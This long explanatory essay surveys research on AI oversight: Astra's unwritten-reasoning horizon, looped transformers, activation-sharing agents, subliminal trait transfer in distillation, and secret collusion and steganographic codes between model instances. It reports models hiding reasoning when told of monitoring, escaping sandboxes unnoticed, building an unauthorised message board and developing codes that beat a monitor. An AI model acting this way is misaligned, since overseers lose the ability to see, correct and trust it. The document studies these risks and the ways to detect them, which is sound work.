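When the team tested Astra in September 2026, the model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the suite had too few hard tasks to show where success starts to fall. The fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, with a lower bound of 13 minutes and no meaningful upper bound. To get a usable estimate, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes, and the team's guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

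This estimate depends heavily on the imaginary benchmarks. The median ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours as their number and length varied. Astra would plausibly score zero on them, since it already does poorly on some short puzzles, but nobody has tested this.

The horizon is also only the point at which Astra fails half the time. With the imaginary benchmarks included, the fitted value of $a$ is about 0.55, so success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The curve reaches 80% at

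$$18.7 \times 4^{-1/0.554} \approx 1.5 \text{ minutes}.$$

A plan that depended on several unwritten steps of 15 or 20 minutes each would therefore be quite likely to fail somewhere.

Horizons also differ widely between tasks, which a single number doesn't show. Astra's median horizon was 24 minutes for competition mathematics but only 1.5 minutes for sudoku and 15 seconds for KenKen, another number puzzle played on a grid. Solving a grid usually takes many dependent steps, while a mathematician may spend most of 40 minutes looking for an idea that a model recognises at once. A half-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do the equivalent of half an hour of step-by-step thinking.

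### The British estimates

The UK's AI Security Institute measured a horizon for mathematics alone. According to OpenAI's system card, it was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's December figures are about 40 and 6 minutes. Astra's horizon is about nine times as long by the system card's figures and about seven times as long by the December ones.

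Contamination is one reason for caution. If Astra saw some of the test problems in training, it could have remembered the answers instead of working them out. AISI itself raised this possibility and said it had limited time for testing, according to a system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The same commentary estimates an expected horizon of 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general ability.

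Memory is a poorer explanation for some of the Think Fast results. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a test built around unfamiliar visual puzzles, and from 44% to 100% on a set of causal reasoning problems. The exact horizon is uncertain, but it seems clear that models can now do much more without written reasoning.

### How far the limit protects an overseer

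Readers disagreed about how much the Think Fast results matter. One argued that a few minutes of planning is enough for a model to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help, and that it could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that even an hour is too short for serious long-term planning or for evading good monitors, as long as companies are moderately competent.

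The transformer architecture supports part of each view. A model can do a short computation at every token, but these computations don't join into one long chain unless the model writes down the results. Repetition allows more attempts and more parallel work, but the longest chain of reasoning stays about the same length.

A model could also write out only the harmless parts of a task and keep the incriminating parts in its activations. *Astra is hard to monitor* therefore rejects OpenAI's inference that the risk is largely confined to tasks that need little written reasoning. How much this matters depends on how often the incriminating part of a task is hard enough to need written reasoning.

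### Recurrent depth

A developer can raise the limit by changing the architecture. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, the activation passes through some of the layers several times before the model produces a token. If an 80-layer model runs 20 of its layers three times each, it has the serial depth of a 120-layer model without additional weights. The design is attractive because it is efficient, but the extra steps do not appear in the text.

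In September 2026, reports that Astra uses this technique caused alarm. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes the fear that Astra is a step towards models with opaque reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company is committed to keeping chains of thought interpretable. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

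Some of the reaction went too far, because a model with a fixed number of loops still has a fixed depth and must write out intermediate steps on hard enough tasks. *Astra is hard to monitor* rejects the idea that Astra thinks in "neuralese", a private language of activations. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the architectural details as rumours and asks whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought.

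OpenAI attributes the fall in Astra's monitorability to greater capability rather than to its architecture. This is compatible with the company's finding that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, as long as Astra loops very little. Only OpenAI could test this directly, by training the same model with and without the loops and comparing their horizons. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, which gives OpenAI's explanation some indirect support.

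A more radical design would let a model reason without writing tokens. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues fed a model's last activation back in as its next input, in place of a token. Each step can then pass on thousands of numbers, whereas a token carries at most 17 bits, and the chain of unwritten steps can be as long as the developer allows. The argument that hard tasks force reasoning into text doesn't apply to such a model. The 25 experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

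### When only the actions are left to read

If a model's reasoning leaves no text, an overseer can still monitor its actions. OpenAI tested this by instructing Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. When the prompt did mention it, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught fewer attacks, even though nobody had asked Astra to evade monitoring. Some successful attacks involved no written reasoning, but a monitor that also saw the actions still caught all of them.

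AISI's December report is more worrying about actions that are less obviously incriminating than attacking a decoy. In simulated tests, the institute had models try to escape a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. A newer model, code-named DERWENT, reached 32%.

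These figures cover only the runs in which the model tried. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated sequences of actions. Monitoring actions therefore works best against elaborate plans, and the short, simple plans it tends to miss also need the least written reasoning.

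### Agents that exchange activations instead of text

Agents now usually coordinate by sending each other text. This is slow because the sender has to write the message token by token and the receiver has to process it again from the beginning. Researchers have therefore built systems in which models pass their internal states to each other directly.

In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), Ramesh and Li pause the receiving model partway through its layers, combine its activation with one from the sender, and let it continue. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu and colleagues train a small network to convert the sender's key-value cache into a form that a different model can use. Both methods are meant to improve efficiency, as is superposition.

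Activations hold far more data than text. If a model has 32 layers and its cache stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 16 bits per number, the cache holds $32 \times 2{,}048 \times 16 = 1{,}048{,}576$ bits per token, while the token itself holds at most 17. Most of this data is redundant when the receiver has the same weights and can see the same text, because it could compute the cache itself, and sharing the cache would only save time.

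When the sender has information that the receiver lacks, such as a private document or the results of its own tests, the cache works as a message. It can contain anything the sender has read or worked out, including things it would never have put in a written summary. An overseer who reads the log will see that a transfer took place and how large it was, but not what it contained.

The overseer also loses the protection of limited depth. If a system takes an activation from one model's upper layers and inserts it into another model's lower layers, the second model can continue where the first stopped. A group of agents could in principle pass a problem around this way and complete a long chain of reasoning without writing any of it down, even if no single agent could do more than a few minutes' worth.

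An overseer can reword a suspicious text message before passing it on, but has no obvious way to reword a cache without changing its meaning, because nobody can say what it means. The overseer could add noise to the numbers or compress them, but this might also damage the legitimate content.

For now this is mostly a concern about future systems. Taylor and colleagues note that current systems store their memories and communicate in text, which helps oversight. They warn that future systems might instead keep memories as vectors. This would extend the same problem over time, because a model could store notes for later use that no person can read. A developer using this design could log all the text that went into each cache or memory. The log would at least show what information the sender had. With the sender's weights, an overseer could also reproduce the transfer exactly, but the result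 would be the same unreadable numbers.

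## Traits passed on through training data that shows no sign of them

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up a trait from its teacher even when the text is unrelated to that trait. In their best-known experiment, a student picked up its teacher's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers the teacher had written.

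### The owl experiment

Researchers told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, that it loved owls. They did this in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model sees before the user's message. They then asked it to continue sequences of numbers, threw out every answer that broke the required format, and kept 10,000 of the rest. Next, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these numbers, without the owl prompt, and asked it to name its favourite animal. It chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*.

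Training on numbers might change a model's favourite animal regardless of the teacher's preference, so researchers also train control students on data from a teacher without the trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, used such controls with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Animal preferences passed to the student through eight further kinds of data, including lists of minerals and summaries of news stories, but not equally well. With news summaries, students of a teacher that preferred whales named whales almost every time, but a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all.

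*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how long a trait lasts when each student becomes the next teacher. The original Qwen2.5-7B mentioned owls in none of 300 answers about animals, while the first teachers, trained on text about owls, mentioned them in every answer. The first students, trained only on numbers, mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation still mentioned them in 21.1%. These rates may not be typical, because the team chose two of the three starting teachers based on how much of their output passed the filter.

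More worrying traits can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues found that teachers fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. Skills can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions, and training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%.

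### Why a small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights, $\theta_0$. Suppose that learning to love owls changes the teacher's weights by a small vector $v$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of outputs that a model with weights $\theta$ produces on the number prompts, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the weights, at $\theta_0$. For a small change,

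$$f(\theta_0 + v) - f(\theta_0) \approx Jv.$$

So $Jv$ is the effect of the love of owls on the numbers. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and learns to imitate the teacher by reducing the squared error $\tfrac12\|f(\theta) - f(\theta_0+v)\|^2$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes its weights by

$$\Delta = -\eta J^\top\bigl(f(\theta_0) - f(\theta_0+v)\bigr) \approx \eta J^\top J v.$$

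The inner product of this change with the teacher's own change is

$$v \cdot \Delta \approx \eta\, v^\top J^\top J v = \eta\,\|Jv\|^2,$$

which cannot be negative. To first order, the student therefore never moves away from the teacher. If $v$ came from one small gradient step that reduced some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss unless $Jv$ is zero. Nothing in the argument depends on what the prompts are about.

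For example, consider a model with two weights, both initially zero. Its liking for owls equals the first weight, and the number it writes equals the sum of the two. Raising the first weight by 1 produces the teacher, so $v = (1, 0)$ and the number also rises by 1. Here $J = (1, 1)$ and $J^\top J v = (1, 1)$, so a student with a step size of ½ raises both weights by ½. The student now writes the same number as the teacher and has half the teacher's liking for owls. Its second weight has also changed, though the teacher's is still zero.

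### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers one small training step and sets no lower limit on how much of the trait the student picks up. For example, if the number depended only on the second weight, $Jv$ would be zero and the student would learn nothing about owls. A real student also trains for thousands of steps, on sampled and filtered tokens instead of the teacher's exact outputs.

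*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines later training steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to classify digits, with no training on the spare outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Without training on any digits or labels, the student classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

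The student's updates pushed it slightly towards digit recognition in about 78% of steps. Its gradient was almost perpendicular to the gradient for learning digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component along the digit gradient at every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This suggests that a slight bias in the updates can add up to a substantial skill.

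In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained students to imitate only the teachers' outputs on digits. The confusion didn't transfer in small convolutional networks, a standard design for images. In a narrow fully connected network, the student made the mistake about 41% as often as its teacher, and wider networks transmitted less. They also found that transfer weakens if the teacher moves too far from the shared starting point, where the approximation behind the theorem no longer holds.

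### When teacher and student are different models

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits through lists of numbers when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the trait lies in how the numbers relate to a particular set of weights, because any capable student should have been able to learn a general code for owls if the lists contained one.

The two-weight example shows why. Suppose a different model writes its second weight *minus* its first. When gradient descent raises this number to match the teacher's, it lowers the first weight, so the model likes owls less. A student with different starting weights also has to make up for every other difference between it and the teacher, and those changes can easily outweigh the trait's effect.

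Transfer doesn't strictly require shared starting weights, however. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between base language models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, and finds that it can be asymmetric between two models. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives one condition under which a student moves towards its teacher but doesn't exclude others. A developer therefore can't rule out transfer just by using a teacher from another model family.

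### Other ways for transfer to fail

Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. The "rank" of the correction limits how complicated it can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank, which differed between animals, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

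The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves named wolves about 50% of the time under the system prompt used in its training. Without a system prompt, it named them 13% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable channel.

That conclusion is reasonable for the open models they tested, but it may be too reassuring in general. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. Transfer can also fail because of how the student is trained, even when the trait is recoverable from the data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), Llama students that had barely changed under the standard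 method acquired the trait when the researchers trained different weights or lengthened the system prompt.

### What the student learns

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to a steering vector, a fixed vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They measured the average difference between the teacher's activations with and without the animal prompt. This shift in activations makes the teacher favour the animal and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can reproduce those numbers by learning a similar shift, which then also affects its answers about animals.

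The evidence for this is fairly strong. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote numbers, almost none of the trait reached the student. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect. The vectors for 16 animal preferences also helped predict which preferences would transfer. Four of the vectors had no effect on the original model's preferences when added directly, and none of the four corresponding preferences passed to a student.

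Schrodi and colleagues had earlier proposed that the signal is in "divergence tokens", the positions at which teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. These make up roughly a tenth of the tokens, and transfer largely disappears if the student doesn't train on them. The two explanations are compatible, because a student can learn about a shift in the teacher's activations only where the shift changes which token the teacher writes.

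### Ordinary prose can carry a trait

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait can pass through sentences whose meaning is fixed in advance. They used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model discarded paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. Students trained on paraphrases from a teacher told to love dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

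They then had the teachers paraphrase sentences that insulted their favourite animal, such as one that called dolphins "vicious bullies". The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, and for eagles by 12.8. Exposure to the word "dolphin" alone doesn't explain this, because a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect.

The meaning of the text contradicted the preference, so the wording must have carried it. But the model with the trait did the paraphrasing, so this experiment doesn't test whether rewriting by a separate, trusted model would remove it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a deliberate variant of the effect can work between different models and survive filtering, and recommends auditing the trained model as well as the data.

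### A hidden channel with no hidden message

Subliminal learning is a hidden channel but not steganography, partly because the teacher doesn't have to intend anything. In many of the experiments, a system prompt does tell the teacher to imbue its answers with love for the animal. But Vo and colleagues gave their teachers the preference through fine-tuning and had them write numbers under an ordinary prompt, and the effect also occurs in digit classifiers, which have no intentions.

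There is also no secret key. Shared weights play a somewhat similar role, since they help determine which models can pick up the trait, but nobody chose them for this purpose and the developer has them too. Finally, training changes the student's behavior by changing its weights, and the student never decodes a message.

This makes the channel a poor way to send messages. Picking out one of 16 animals takes four bits, and students typically train on 10,000 examples to acquire one preference. Two running copies of a model would need a faster channel to coordinate in secret. The danger is that a single acquired disposition can influence everything the student does.

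### Why reading the data doesn't help

A content filter checks for examples with undesirable meaning, but no individual example in the owl data means anything about owls. The trait exists only as a slight shift in how often the teacher chose one number over another. A reader who doesn't know what the same model would have written without the trait has no baseline for comparison. Cloud and colleagues found that language models couldn't identify the trait by inspecting the data.

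An overseer with access to the teacher's base model can do better. Suppose the teacher wrote its answers under a system prompt $s^*$. Hu and colleagues consider how well the base model predicts those answers under some other prompt $s$. Its expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = H + D\bigl(P(\cdot \mid s^*)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s)\bigr),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the teacher's answers and $D$ is relative entropy. The loss is lowest when $s$ is the true prompt. In their experiments, it was 0.410 with the true prompt and 0.516 with the default one, so the trait leaves a measurable trace. The difficulty is guessing which prompt to test.

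Hu and colleagues search for the trait by optimising a "soft prompt", a list of vectors used in place of words. They then ask the model to describe the soft prompt in words and keep the sentences that best predict the data. This method named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while a language model that proposed prompts after seeing examples and scores never did. The method was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt.

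Another approach is to estimate how much each piece of data contributes to the unwanted behaviour and remove the pieces that contribute most. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one model, this worked well for a preference for dogs but much less well for a preference for elephants. Removing divergence tokens was usually more effective, but identifying them requires teacher models with other traits for comparison. Attribution requires the overseer to know what behaviour to look for.

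### Looking for the trait in the student

Behavioural tests can miss a trait that the student shows only in some contexts. Without the default system prompt, Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but a probe showed that their activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every question.

Egan and colleagues look for an unknown trait in the student's weights. They have the same teacher generate data for several different tasks and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how the changes vary between tasks, their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

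$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta.$$

Summarising news and continuing number sequences require different skills, so the weight changes for those skills vary from task to task. The teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way on every task. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ suppresses the directions that vary between tasks and leaves the consistent one.

Removing this direction from a student trained on a further task eliminated the animal preference with almost no loss of performance. Greatly amplifying it made the model mention the animal in reply to unrelated questions, which would reveal the trait to an overseer. However, the method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested the method only on animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model, not on backdoors (behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger).

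## Secret coordination between model instances

Instances that run at the same time can exchange messages, whereas traits pass between models slowly through training data. Developers often have several instances work together as agents, each with its own role and information, and the agents write to each other to do their tasks. If some of them used those messages to pursue a different aim, every message could still look like ordinary work.

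In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) gave the first formal account of this risk. They define collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. In secret collusion, the agents also conceal this coordination from their overseer through hidden channels that look like innocuous communication.

### What secret collusion needs

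Agents need a shared aim, a channel to communicate through and a code that both sides understand.

An ordinary reward can give agents a reason to collude secretly. Suppose agents trading for an investor score 8 points if they follow the rules and 10 if they rig prices together, but lose 5 points if the overseer notices the rigging. Collusion then scores 5 if noticed and 10 if not, so training on this reward favours secret collusion. Motwani and colleagues stress that this requires no intention to deceive, only a reward that misses part of what the designer wanted.

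Their argument assumes that the overseer never notices secret collusion. If the overseer notices it with probability $q$, its average score is $10 - 5q$, which beats honest trading only if $q$ is below 0.4. More generally, secret collusion pays if

$$q < \frac{\text{gain from colluding}}{\text{penalty for getting caught}},$$

so even an unreliable detector can remove the incentive if the penalty is large enough. The drawback is that the penalty also rewards anything that makes collusion harder to notice, much as penalties on written reasoning rewarded a change of wording.

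Agents that work together usually have a channel available, because they have to communicate, but agents can also create one. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents with separate tasks coordinated by turning shared infrastructure into an unauthorised message board. Agents have little need to encode their messages on a channel that no overseer is monitoring.

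Model instances need a shared code to coordinate secretly over a monitored channel. The sender and receiver must agree on the possible hidden messages and on how to encode and decode them. An overseer would see any open discussion of the code, so the instances must either share it from the start or develop it as they work.

### Why copies may agree on a code without meeting

People who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with two agents who each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. If both pick number $i$ with probability $p_i$, they match with probability

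$$\sum_i p_i^2.$$

Suppose two copies of a model each pick one of 100 numbers without communicating. If every number is equally likely, they match 1% of the time. But if they have the same favourite number and each picks it 70% of the time, they match at least $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of the time. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so in the same situation they have the same favourites.

Motwani and colleagues report that GPT-4 chose the same number as a copy of itself about half the time. It also agreed with a copy on a simple code in about 56% of attempts, but on a complex one in only about 16%. They concluded that the models of the time weren't capable of advanced steganography, although GPT-4 did markedly better than its predecessors.

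More recent models were trained very differently, and some of their shared expectations are strong. Dineen and colleagues asked separate instances of GPT-5.6 Sol to match four values with four sentences about the weather. Instances acting as senders and as receivers favoured the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. When a sender used this order, a new receiver identified every value before the two had interacted. When the researchers chose a conflicting order, the receiver at first got every value wrong.

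This kind of agreement doesn't extend to everything. With compass directions, senders and receivers chose the same code when the researchers asked them separately, but receivers began the game well short of perfect accuracy. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tests coordination between isolated instances more strictly. It alternates the right answer between the same two words, so a fixed preference for one word succeeds only half the time. It attributes successful coordination to tendencies the instances share from training.

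If model instances share a code because they have the same weights, an overseer with those weights could ask another copy of the model to read it. This is harder when two agents develop the code through their own experience.

### Codes that develop because they work

In 2024, Mathew and colleagues found that hidden messages can emerge without anyone asking for them when a misspecified reward favours collusion and an overseer tries to prevent it. According to Dineen and colleagues, one version of the study changed the models' weights through training. In a second version, the weights stayed fixed, and separate models used batches of labelled results to rewrite the agents' instructions. The hidden messages could survive paraphrasing when the agents' strategies had been optimised to withstand it.

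In both versions, something outside the conversation improved the agents' strategy. Dineen and colleagues tested whether two agents could develop a code without such help. In their main experiment, a security company's agent knew which of four network connections was malicious. Its instructions were to keep this confidential and to write a short summary of the same public report each time. A customer's agent read the summary and chose a connection to block, and the pair scored if that connection was the malicious one.

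Neither agent had a code or an example of one. Nobody told the receiver the right answer, even after a wrong guess. Both agents learned whether the pair had scored, and the sender also saw which connection the receiver had blocked. A monitor, itself an instance of GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each summary with the report and blocked unsupported claims, disclosures and apparent codes.

After 60 rounds, the researchers tested each pair on new cases. They ran ten games with each sender, always with GPT-5.6 Sol as the receiver. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and a blocked summary counted as a failure.

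| Sender | Accuracy | Accuracy without the receiver's history | Summaries delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 26.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 30.0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 30.6% | 10% |

The receiver evidently got the answer from the wording. When the researchers replaced Sol's summary with one it had written for a different connection, the receiver switched to that connection in all 160 tests. A receiver without the history of the game could learn almost nothing from the wording, but one given just the latest eight rounds was 95.6% accurate. The differences in wording could be as small as the word order in a routine phrase.

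This is steganographic messaging rather than steganographic reasoning. It carries almost two bits per summary, enough to pass on a secret piece by piece. The pairs had a strong incentive to develop a code because the score rewarded what the instructions prohibited. The experiment therefore shows that some models can and will do so when their score and instructions conflict in this way, but not that they do so whenever they work together.

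Rewriting the summaries weakened the channel but didn't stop pairs from forming one. When a separate instance of Sol rewrote the final summaries from the ten Sol games, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. But in three new games with rewriting from the first round, the pairs adapted and reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, compared with 100% in matching games without rewriting. Three games is a small sample, but the results suggest that researchers should let agents practise against a defence before judging how well it works.

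The monitor was at a serious disadvantage because it saw each summary in isolation. In a simpler version of the game, Dineen and colleagues later worked out the code from the final messages and the private values behind them. They could then decode fourth-round messages more accurately than the receiver had at the time. An overseer who keeps both the messages and the sender's private information could look for the same link between them.

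### Judging a group by its results

Another approach is to check whether some agents do suspiciously well at the expense of others, without looking at the messages. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built simulated workplaces for this, with tasks such as dividing up software work and transferring patients between hospitals. The researchers know how many points every combination of actions earns, so they can calculate a group's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible result.

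An individual agent's regret is the number of points it could have gained by changing its own action while everyone else's stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is

$$\text{average regret of the other agents} - \text{average regret of its members}.$$

If the members could each have gained 1 more point and the others 3 more, the advantage is 2. Nakamura and colleagues also had a language model read the agents' conversations and score them for signs of collusion.

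Nakamura and colleagues then gave a private channel to two agents with ordinary, cooperative instructions. Compared with a version without the channel, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but the conversation score rose noticeably in only 2. They describe this as unprompted, mostly hidden collusion. The rise in 11 models is weak evidence, though, because if the channel had no effect, chance alone would produce a rise in 11 or more of 19 models about a third of the time. The result is much stronger for agents instructed to favour their own pair, at 15 of 19 models on both measures.

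Some agents also wrote messages planning to collude but then took actions that didn't help the coalition, so a monitor that reads only messages would overstate the harm. In a hospital simulation, the researchers told a coalition to benefit itself without reducing the hospital's overall result. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually gained an advantage while overall regret stayed at the level of an honest group, so an overseer who checked only the overall result would have missed the collusion.

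The method works best in the laboratory, because real workplaces rarely have a known best result. It also requires the researchers to know who belongs to the coalition. A private channel gives two agents more opportunity to communicate as well as more secrecy, so some of their advantage may come from ordinary teamwork. Nakamura and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of teamwork from that of secrecy.

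### Looking for statistical dependence

If a hidden message affects what the receiver does, the sender's text and the receiver's action should be statistically related. An overseer can look for this relationship without decoding the message. The usual measure is mutual information, which a perfectly secure scheme is designed to maximise between its text and its message. In the network security game, the mutual information would be two bits if each connection always had its own wording, and zero if the wording were unrelated to the connection.

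In a small sample, even unrelated quantities appear slightly related. A permutation test allows for this. The overseer calculates the statistic for the real pairs of texts and outcomes, then randomly re-pairs them a thousand times and recalculates it each time. If the real value is higher than 990 of the shuffled ones, a coincidence is unlikely.

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector that combines such tests with statistics on word choice, timing and tool use. It is meant for markets and other settings where agents from several companies interact and no company can inspect another's models. The paper contains only placeholder numbers for the detector's performance, so its main contributions so far are the design and a limit on what any such detector can achieve.

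The limit uses Cachin's relative entropy, here written $\varepsilon$ and measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If a detector raises false alarms at a rate $\alpha$, the share of collusion it catches is at most

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and a false alarm rate of 1%, this is $0.01 + 0.05 = 6\%$. An overseer who sees only part of the traffic does even worse. If the overseer sees a quarter of the messages and each contributes equally to the evidence, the 5-point margin over false alarms shrinks to 2.5 points.

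The limit applies to whatever record the overseer examines at once. Over 100 independent rounds, the relative entropy adds up to 0.5 nats and the limit rises to 51%, so examining many rounds together helps the overseer a lot. Detectors that start afresh in each session lose this benefit. Ghanem identifies slow communication across sessions as a major blind spot and suggests linking each agent's records over time.

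An agent can also signal to others by choosing which true facts to mention. Such a message has no odd wording or timing, so only its relationship with the outcome can reveal the signal. That relationship may be legitimate, since an agent's report of a broken server, for example, should change what the other agents do.

Secret coordination between copies of one model is also hard to detect because the copies can act alike without communicating. For example, two copies that manage different investment funds might both sell a share because they have the same weights and read the same news. To find evidence of a channel, the overseer has to compare cases in which the public information was the same and only one agent's private information differed. Researchers can do this fairly easily in an experiment by repeating a case and changing one secret, but in a real market each case happens only once.

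### Combining probes on several agents

An overseer with access to every agent's activations can look for signs of collusion inside the models. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, developed a framework for this called HELIOS and a set of tests called NARCBench. They first train a probe to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones. The probe finds a direction $d$ in activation space, and an agent with activation $z$ gets the score

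$$s = z \cdot d.$$

A group test then combines the agents' scores. The simplest test uses the highest score. Another, for groups of four with two suspected colluders, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

Suppose the scores in one group are 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and −0.2. The highest score is 2.1 and the difference is 2.0. In a second group, whose honest members are discussing a fraud case, the topic might raise everyone's score, to 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9. The highest score is still 2.1, but the difference is only 0.1. The difference is therefore the better test when the topic affects everyone, while the highest score is better when a single agent stands out. Rose and colleagues argue that no single test is likely to be best for every kind of collusion, and no test was best for every kind in their experiments.

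They trained the probes on simulated committees of four that voted on medical, financial and other decisions. In half the runs, two members had instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning. The researchers then tested the probes, without further training, on a game of blackjack. One colluder counted cards and signalled the count to a partner in ordinary table talk, using a code they had agreed on privately. Two honest agents played at the same table.

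The best group test for each of four open-weight models detected collusion in blackjack with an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. Language models that read the table talk did much worse. Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games, even with examples from the committee task.

These results are impressive, but the sample was small. One of the tests caught every colluding game at a nominal false alarm rate of 1%. With only 20 honest games, a single false alarm would be a rate of 5%, so the 1% figure means there were none. A detector with a true false alarm rate as high as 14% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 20 honest games.

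The probes did less well on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news stories. On these, the best method for one model caught 38% of the collusion at a 1% false alarm rate. Rose and colleagues also used a task in which two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from seeing enough of it to judge. The researchers counted it as collusion when an agent approved work it couldn't check. This happened in 229 of 480 rounds, and the agents' explanations mentioned it in only two of them. The AUROC of the five group tests ranged from 0.49 to 0.73.

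Nobody had told the agents to collude in that last task, so it is closer to what an overseer would face. But the low scores are hard to interpret because the agents may have judged badly rather than colluded, in which case there was no plan for a probe to find.

### An instruction is not a decision

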